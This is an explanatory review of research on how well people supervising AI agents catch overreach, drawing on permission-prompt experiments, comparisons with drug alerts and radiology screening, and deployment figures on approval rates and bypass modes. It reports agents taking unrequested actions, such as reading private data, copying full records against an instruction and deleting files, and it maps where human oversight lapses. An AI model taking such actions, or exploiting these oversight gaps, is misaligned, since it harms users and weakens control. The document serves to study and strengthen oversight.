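*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied overreach in everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The assistant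 had no access to real accounts.

Yan compared three permission designs. One group reviewed every action and approved or refused it. A second group had a model that let 8 ordinary actions through and referred the remaining 10, including all the overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

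| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when shown | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 on average | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 40% |

People asked to approve or reject every action let through 96 of 238 overreach actions, a catch rate of about 60%. Of the required actions, 94% went ahead, so people weren't refusing indiscriminately. They took about eight seconds per decision.

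This rate only loosely measures how often people catch dangerous actions, because much of the overreach was not dangerous. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. Approval rates in this group ranged from 21% for the public post to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding the airport call, participants approved 66 of 204 overreach actions (32%).

#### Why rules written in advance protected less

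Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask first", 16 to "never" and 10 to "go ahead". Only "never" and "go ahead" rules decide an action in advance, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group still triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The "go ahead" rules let another 15 run automatically, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

Participants were reluctant to ban a category even when a ban wouldn't have interfered with their tasks. None of the day's tasks required access to private information, yet 23 of 35 people chose to be asked about it and only 10 chose "never". Choosing to be asked was reasonable, since they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. But several were more permissive when asked to approve an action than when Yan had asked them, before the task, how an assistant should handle similar cases. Yan had put these questions to all participants.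 In 56 instances, an action matched a case where a rule-writer had answered "never", but their rule said to ask. They approved 24 of these actions.

Many rule-writers chose "ask first", which explains why so many decisions came back to them. It doesn't explain why they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Part of the difference may come from who saw the requests. For example, participants who had banned access to private information were never asked whether the agent could read their messages, so only the more willing participants answered that request. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-writers blocked less overreach even when automatic blocks are counted. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already been careful enough, but the experiment can't test that.

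Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between rule-writers and people who approved every action was similar, at 25 percentage points, but this comparison included only 16 rule-writers.

The group with the model provides a limited test of proposals that agents should ask only about actions that matter. The model removed most of the ordinary requests, so 7 of the 10 prompts these participants saw were overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for people asked to approve every action. The participants with the model were no more careful, and approved slightly more of the overreach. This is weak evidence against such proposals, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Reducing the number of prompts could still help in a session with hundreds.

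### Why the catch rates were 14% and 60%

The two experiments differ in so many ways that the gap between their results can't measure the effect of any one difference. Comparisons within a single study give a better idea of the effects of some of these differences.

#### The number of prompts

Fatigue within a session explains little of the gap between the two experiments, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, compared with 60% in Yan's experiment. The proportion of harmful requests may matter more, though neither experiment varied it. Overreach made up more than a third of what Yan's participants saw, so after two or three odd proposals they had good reason to expect another. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

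Reviewing habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the same period, which suggests that reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

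Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify approving more of it with fewer comments. They also had no count of the bad code that reviewers approved, so they can show that approvals changed but not that reviewers caught a smaller share of bad code.

#### The wording of the request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed what the prompt showed while keeping the actions the same. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, so someone who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the instruction.

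Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four types of prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth type contained the same facts as the log but summed up the combined effect in a sentence, and people who used it approved 24.2% of the malicious requests.

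The improvement from the log to the summary could be due to chance, but the drop in the share of malicious requests that people missed, from 55.0% to 24.2%, is large. People took longer to decide with the better prompts, a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues warn that people who rarely see malicious requests may behave differently.

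Most prompts in real products are of the less helpful kind, showing a raw command on one line (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*). Users can't always tell what even a short command does. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

Yan's participants read plain sentences such as "Read your private messages", which probably explains much of their higher catch rate. Researchers would have to show similar people the same dangerous commands with and without a plain description to measure the effect.

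#### The type of harm

The choice of actions could by itself produce a gap this wide. Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action refused 79% of the public posts but only 12% of the calls to the airport, although the prompts had the same format. The 12% is close to the refusal rate for Anthropic's testers.

Severity would seem to predict the opposite result, however, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than an airport lounge pass. People may have responded differently because some harms are easier to picture. Most people know at once how they feel about an assistant reading their messages, but a destructive command means little to a tester who hasn't worked out what it would delete. Neither experiment presented both kinds of harm to the same people.

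#### Expertise

The testers were professionals, so their expertise should also have given them an advantage. But it's unclear how many could read a command fluently, because they are "professional testers" in Anthropic's text and "paid developers" in the caption that Willison reproduced.

Findings from other studies differ on how much expertise helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

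By contrast, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that technical professionals were no better than other people at noticing that an attacker had manipulated their agent. Knowing how to program probably doesn't help people much unless they examine the code.

#### Attention

Yan instructed participants to judge the assistant's actions and gave them no other task. Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their work, so they faced the conflict between two jobs that Mitchell and colleagues describe. This may be the most important difference between the experiments, but neither can separate its effect from those of the other differences. A test could give the same commands to two groups of developers, with one group only reviewing them and the other also coding.

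Reviewers are also poor judges of their own attention. In 34 of the 43 cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix a hidden fault, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An obvious failure seemed to make them more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The evidence for this difference is weak at best, since only six people were in the group that saw a correct result in between.

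Supervision can help when people pay attention to what the agent is doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, so they could miss manipulative designs there.

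### Why people click through

People who approve agents' requests at work give several reasons for not reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About a third of the 107 had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped worrying after seeing many similar requests, and said there were too many to go through. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Others were rushing to meet a deadline.

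Some developers had a better reason to approve everything, because their agent worked in a sandbox. This can be sensible if the agent can't reach anything valuable, so a high approval rate isn't always a sign of carelessness. But the habit becomes dangerous if the developer keeps it on a machine with access to live data.

Just under half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. About 77% said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Checking selectively depends on recognising these requests, and people have to read a command to see that it deletes something. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so they may have missed the signs that practitioners say they look for. The survey can't show how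 often people catch dangerous actions, because respondents may not notice or admit how often they click without reading.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful when approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer can check every line of a finished program and still miss a command that copied a password while the agent was working, because the command doesn't appear in the code.

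Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both awareness and approval. This gives little reason to expect that warning developers about accidents would raise the catch rate, though the survey doesn't show that awareness makes anyone careless.

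## What medical alerts, security warnings and screening show about approval

Weak catch rates like those in the agent experiments were already a problem in other fields. Doctors override most of the drug-safety warnings they see, and radiologists and airport screeners miss targets they are able to recognise. Studies in these fields can separate causes that the agent experiments mixed together, such as how rare a harmful request is and how often the reviewer has seen a similar one.

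### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the system may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts badly with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these systems and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

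The upper end of that range is similar to the 86% of planted commands that Anthropic's testers approved, but an override isn't always a mistake. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against patients' charts and judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interactions. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

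Many alerts don't call for any response. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who responded perfectly to these alerts would override 91% of them. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors have stopped paying attention unless researchers also know which alerts justified action.

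*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) has enough detail for a rough estimate of doctors' catch rate. It covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alert system had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

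If the same share applied to all overrides, prescribers accepted 40 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode 19. They would have followed at most about two-thirds of the alerts that mattered, and fewer if some accepted alerts were unnecessary. This estimate is shaky because the sample came only from the heaviest overriders, but it is still far above the 14% of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. One likely reason is that a drug alert describes the danger, while a permission prompt often shows only a command.

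The evidence that fewer alerts lead to better responses is suggestive but thin. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* (2023) cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. But patients who set off many alerts often take many drugs, and their doctors may have good reasons to override them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists several remedies that proved feasible in single-site studies, including ranking alerts by severity and requiring doctors to justify overriding severe ones.

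Showing doctors only the alerts labelled severe may not stop them from overriding most of them. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". Half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners, and the system did not use patient details that would have ruled out some warnings. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The doctors had learned, mostly correctly, that a "very severe" alert rarely required action.

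### Habituation to security warnings

False alarms give people a reason to ignore warnings, but repetition alone also weakens their response, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (2021) describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

Some of that drop is harmless, because people don't need to reread a message they remember. Skimming an agent's permission prompt is riskier, because the box looks the same each time but the command inside it changes.

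Brain imaging helps to separate habituation from tiredness. The same review describes experiments using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, which is too early for fatigue to be a good explanation. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) also used functional MRI to study repeated warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. However, a weaker response in the visual areas doesn't show that someone will make a worse decision, so the imaging supports habituation as a mechanism but can't be used to estimate a catch rate.

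People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *When information security depends on font size* (2022) notes that experience with similar-looking notifications may carry over to a new one. This is a problem for coding agents, which may use the same box to ask for approval to list a folder and to delete a database. Making dangerous requests look different should help, but only while they remain uncommon. Habituation is also frequent in familiar tasks that people want to finish quickly, according to *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026), which studied mobile payments.

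### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a search experiment by the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Targets are also rare in real screening, with three or four cancers for every thousand women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

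Observers might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of targets that an observer reports and F is the share of target-free images on which they raise a false alarm, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, c, rises as the observer demands more evidence.

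Suppose an observer misses 7% of common targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images. Then d′ is about 2.95 and c is 0. If targets become rare and the observer misses 30% of them with the same d′, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.8%, and c rises to about 0.95. The observer can still distinguish targets as well as before but is more willing to report that no target is present.

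This is close to what researchers find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose strongly, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the shift is well established, but its average size is probably somewhat overestimated, because smaller studies reported bigger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

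Dangerous agent actions are also rare. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so the low-prevalence effect alone would make them catch a smaller share than Yan's participants did. Danger is probably rarer still in ordinary work, where reviewers may catch even less of it. Without a count of the harmless commands the testers refused, nobody can calculate whether they failed to recognise the danger or needed too much evidence to refuse.

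In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Telling reviewers to refuse more readily may help with a change of criterion, but it does not help when their attention has drifted.

### Following wrong suggestions

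Another problem is automation bias, in which a machine's proposal sways the person reviewing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

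| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how well the same radiologists would have rated those images without a suggestion.

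A later experiment made that comparison with a commercial product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme to read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

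The readers coped better with false alarms. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. So the AI misled them most when it failed to mark a cancer. An ordinary permission prompt is similar, since it doesn't distinguish a dangerous command from the last twenty. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the researchers call the experiment a pilot study. It was small, and the readers always worked without AI first, but they also looked at the missed cancers less closely when using AI.

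False alarms can still mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

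#### A trial in which AI helped

These results seem to conflict with a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it also helped them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

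Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also 12% less common in the AI group, though chance could explain that difference. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

The trial and the experiments are compatible because they count different cases. Suppose an AI system detects 90% of cancers, and radiologists find 75% of those alone and 90% with the AI's help. Suppose also that they find the cancers the AI misses at the British readers' rates, 71% alone and 39% with AI. Total detection then rises from about 75% to 85%, even though the radiologists find far fewer of the cancers the AI misses.

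A catch rate is the share of dangerous proposals that reviewers stop, so the experiments with wrong suggestions are the closer comparison. The Swedish trial is better evidence on whether the whole arrangement does more good than harm. A company could reasonably adopt an agent because overall results improve, but that improvement wouldn't prove that its reviewers will stop the agent's worst actions.

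### Bulk approval at an insurer

Reviewers can also fail because their employer never gave them a real chance to review. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to check some claims against a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, it went to a company doctor to sign a denial on medical grounds.

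Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one said that fifty took about ten seconds.

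Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. A federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and a trial was set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

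If the reporting is right, the doctors' alertness hardly mattered. They lacked the information to disagree with the algorithm, and monthly scorecards showed how many cases each of them had cleared. A former executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

The doctors also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, a doctor himself, needed an outside reviewer to establish that his $350 vitamin D test had been medically necessary. The reviewer's decision came seven months after the test.

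Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this case. But it does show why the time spent on each decision is worth recording. A long review may still be careless, but an average of 1.2 seconds rules out serious reading. An organisation that counts approvals as evidence of oversight should be able to show that its reviewers had time to read what they approved.

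### What made review work

Cutting the number of requests helps most if the remaining ones are much more likely to matter. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's example of an AI system that removes half of all mammograms from radiologists' workload. The share of mammograms showing cancer would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%, so radiologists would still be searching for something very rare. If one agent action in a thousand is dangerous, a filter would have to remove 99% of the harmless actions, without removing the dangerous one, to raise the dangerous share of what the reviewer sees to about a tenth.

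Reviewers also need information that lets them disagree. The Swedish radiologists had the mammograms and could judge them independently of the AI, while Cigna's doctors reportedly had no patient file. For someone supervising an agent, the equivalent is a fuller prompt, like those that helped people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

#### Feedback and planted targets

Feedback helps only in certain forms. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who were told after every image whether they had been right showed a larger low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer gets similar feedback when one approved command after another runs without trouble.

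Planting extra targets has worked better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, at least half of them containing a T, raised the share of real targets students found. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, that share rose from 68% to 76%. A further test suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback on them was not essential.

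Many countries require something similar at airports. Software adds an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, notifies the screener immediately if they spot it, and records their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

But the benefit is narrow. When Becker and colleagues had participants search for both T and O but planted only one of the letters, the participants got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking showed that planted targets drew participants' eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make participants inspect more of the display. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) also found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

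This affects the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which are known errors planted in an agent's output. If a company plants only destructive commands, its reviewers may learn to notice those but still miss commands that copy private data. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch any danger the company hadn't planted.

#### Time and authority to refuse

Reviewers need extra time to be careful, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will be. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the remedies that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, along with eye-trackers that showed people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. A reviewer who has already decided that nothing is wrong may wait for the approval button to become active without checking anything further.

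Authority means that a reviewer's refusal is respected and has little downside for the reviewer. The Cigna scorecards rewarded speed, so a doctor who stopped to investigate would have looked unproductive. A developer working alone has full authority over their agent but is under pressure to finish. The legal authority that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for overseers doesn't remove that pressure.

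### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A drug alert raises an objection to a decision the doctor has already made. When an agent asks for permission, the person has to come up with any objection to what it proposes. The nearest equivalent to a drug alert would be a classifier that stops a suspicious command and explains why, so high override rates for alerts are better evidence about such a classifier than about ordinary permission prompts.

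Screeners also know roughly what they are looking for, and each image contains most of what they need to judge it. An agent's command may be dangerous only because of what the agent did ten steps earlier or what is stored on the machine. This makes the reviewer's task harder than visual search, because even a reviewer who studies such a command carefully could approve it. On the other hand, developers can often undo an agent's edits, while a radiologist may not get another chance to catch a missed cancer.

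A mammogram also stays the same whatever the radiologist decides, but an agent may try again after a refusal, so the reviewer may have to catch the same danger several times. If a reviewer refuses 60% of dangerous requests and the agent tries three times, the reviewer refuses all three only about 22% of the time, assuming the decisions are independent. They probably aren't, since a reviewer who has just refused a command should be suspicious of the next one. Even so, a catch rate for single requests can overstate the protection against an agent that keeps trying.

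## How closely deployed agents are supervised, and what has gone wrong

A radiologist in a screening programme looks at every mammogram, however briefly. But many users of coding agents have turned off approval requests, so their sessions have no reviewer whose catch rate could be measured. The most detailed figures on how common this is come from Anthropic and describe its own products.

### How much supervision users keep

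In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions that agents took through its public API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

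Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is watching for danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have had that effect. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correcting.

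Agents are also harder to watch when they work for a long time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users could easily have waited for the result. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a terminal for that long. These turns later shortened somewhat.

Anthropic had Claude judge each action in the API data from its context. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. The 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Some companies may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

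The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is less reassuring for a long task than for a single action. If these actions were spread randomly, an agent that took a hundred actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so most long tasks would contain none and a few would contain many.

People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, which included finding unknown security flaws and writing a compiler. Supervision is therefore lowest in the kind of work that capability tests tend to imitate.

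The agent's own questions make up for some of this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation. Nobody answers these questions in an autonomous evaluation, so it can't measure how much harm the answers would have prevented.

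### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Users may be approving prompts without paying attention, but the approval rate can't show whether they are, just as override rates can't show whether doctors ignore drug alerts. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those 10 approves 99.9% of all prompts, and one who refuses only a single dangerous prompt approves 99.99%. Real users refuse about 300 in 10,000, so if dangerous prompts are about this rare, most refusals must have another cause, such as the developer thinking a command is pointless. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence of inattention, because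 testers refused only 13.6% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they clearly don't approve everything. The 39% probably reflects disagreement about the approach more than detection of danger. A plan gives users much more to disagree with because it sets out several choices in ordinary language before the agent has done the work. Developers have also often asked for the plan in order to review it, and may reject it just to get a better one. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful steps people catch in plans.

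Researchers could still investigate the gap by planting the same destructive step in a plan for some developers and in a permission prompt for others, then comparing how often each group caught it. If developers caught it far more often in plans, companies would have a good reason to ask them to focus on reviewing plans.

### Prompts that never appear

Users can also write an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a permission prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

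A narrow rule, such as one that only allows a code-formatting tool, may do little harm, but many rules are much broader. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly half of users had in effect given up approving shell commands. If they are shares of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users had.

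A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where nearly every action runs immediately, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anthropic published these figures a week before it began making auto mode the default, so some of these users may have since switched to automated review.

A user in "manual approval" mode may therefore see few of the agent's commands. If they have set a rule that broadly allows Python commands, the agent can run scripts that could delete their files without asking them. Auto mode ignores such rules so that the classifier can check the commands, but the rules apply again when the user switches back to manual approval, so switching could remove a check.

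### Figures from other developers

Other companies have published much less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says it is important for users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly over long runs, but does not report how many do.

Default settings offer some indirect evidence of how closely agents are supervised. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six coding agents and finds that, by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before their built-in tools changed a project's files, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. The 97% approval rate can't be applied to products that ask about different things, because users of a product that never asks about routine edits may approve a smaller share of requests even if they are equally attentive.

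Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. A quarter of coding sessions start in bypass mode, which suggests looser supervision, but the survey is older and covers other kinds of agents. A company has more reason to restrict an agent that serves customers than a developer has to restrict one on their own laptop.

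### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes under manual approval and auto mode. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

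Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they do, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can do serious damage, so those sessions could look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good. The two groups may also differ in experience or task length. Random assignment would have made such differences unlikely to explain a large gap.

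The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety system didn't flag. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. If 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm, auto mode has more harmful sessions (72 versus 63) despite its lower percentage. These flag counts are invented because Anthropic doesn't give the real ones. A difference in flagging rates is quite possible, for example if the system flags sessions in which the classifier has just blocked something.

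The 6.3% still shows that serious unrequested harm occurred in sessions where the user had kept the manual approval setting on, whatever would have happened in auto mode. Some of these users presumably approved the harmful action. Others may never have seen it because an allow-rule let it through. Anthropic doesn't separate the two cases.

Careful reviewers may well do better than the classifier. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. The company concluded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Employees had refused some of these actions during their work, so people do sometimes catch overreach outside experiments. The test doesn't measure how often they miss it, because it included only known cases.

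### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints give more detail about how supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

The researchers judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no human approval step. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A few reports had both problems.

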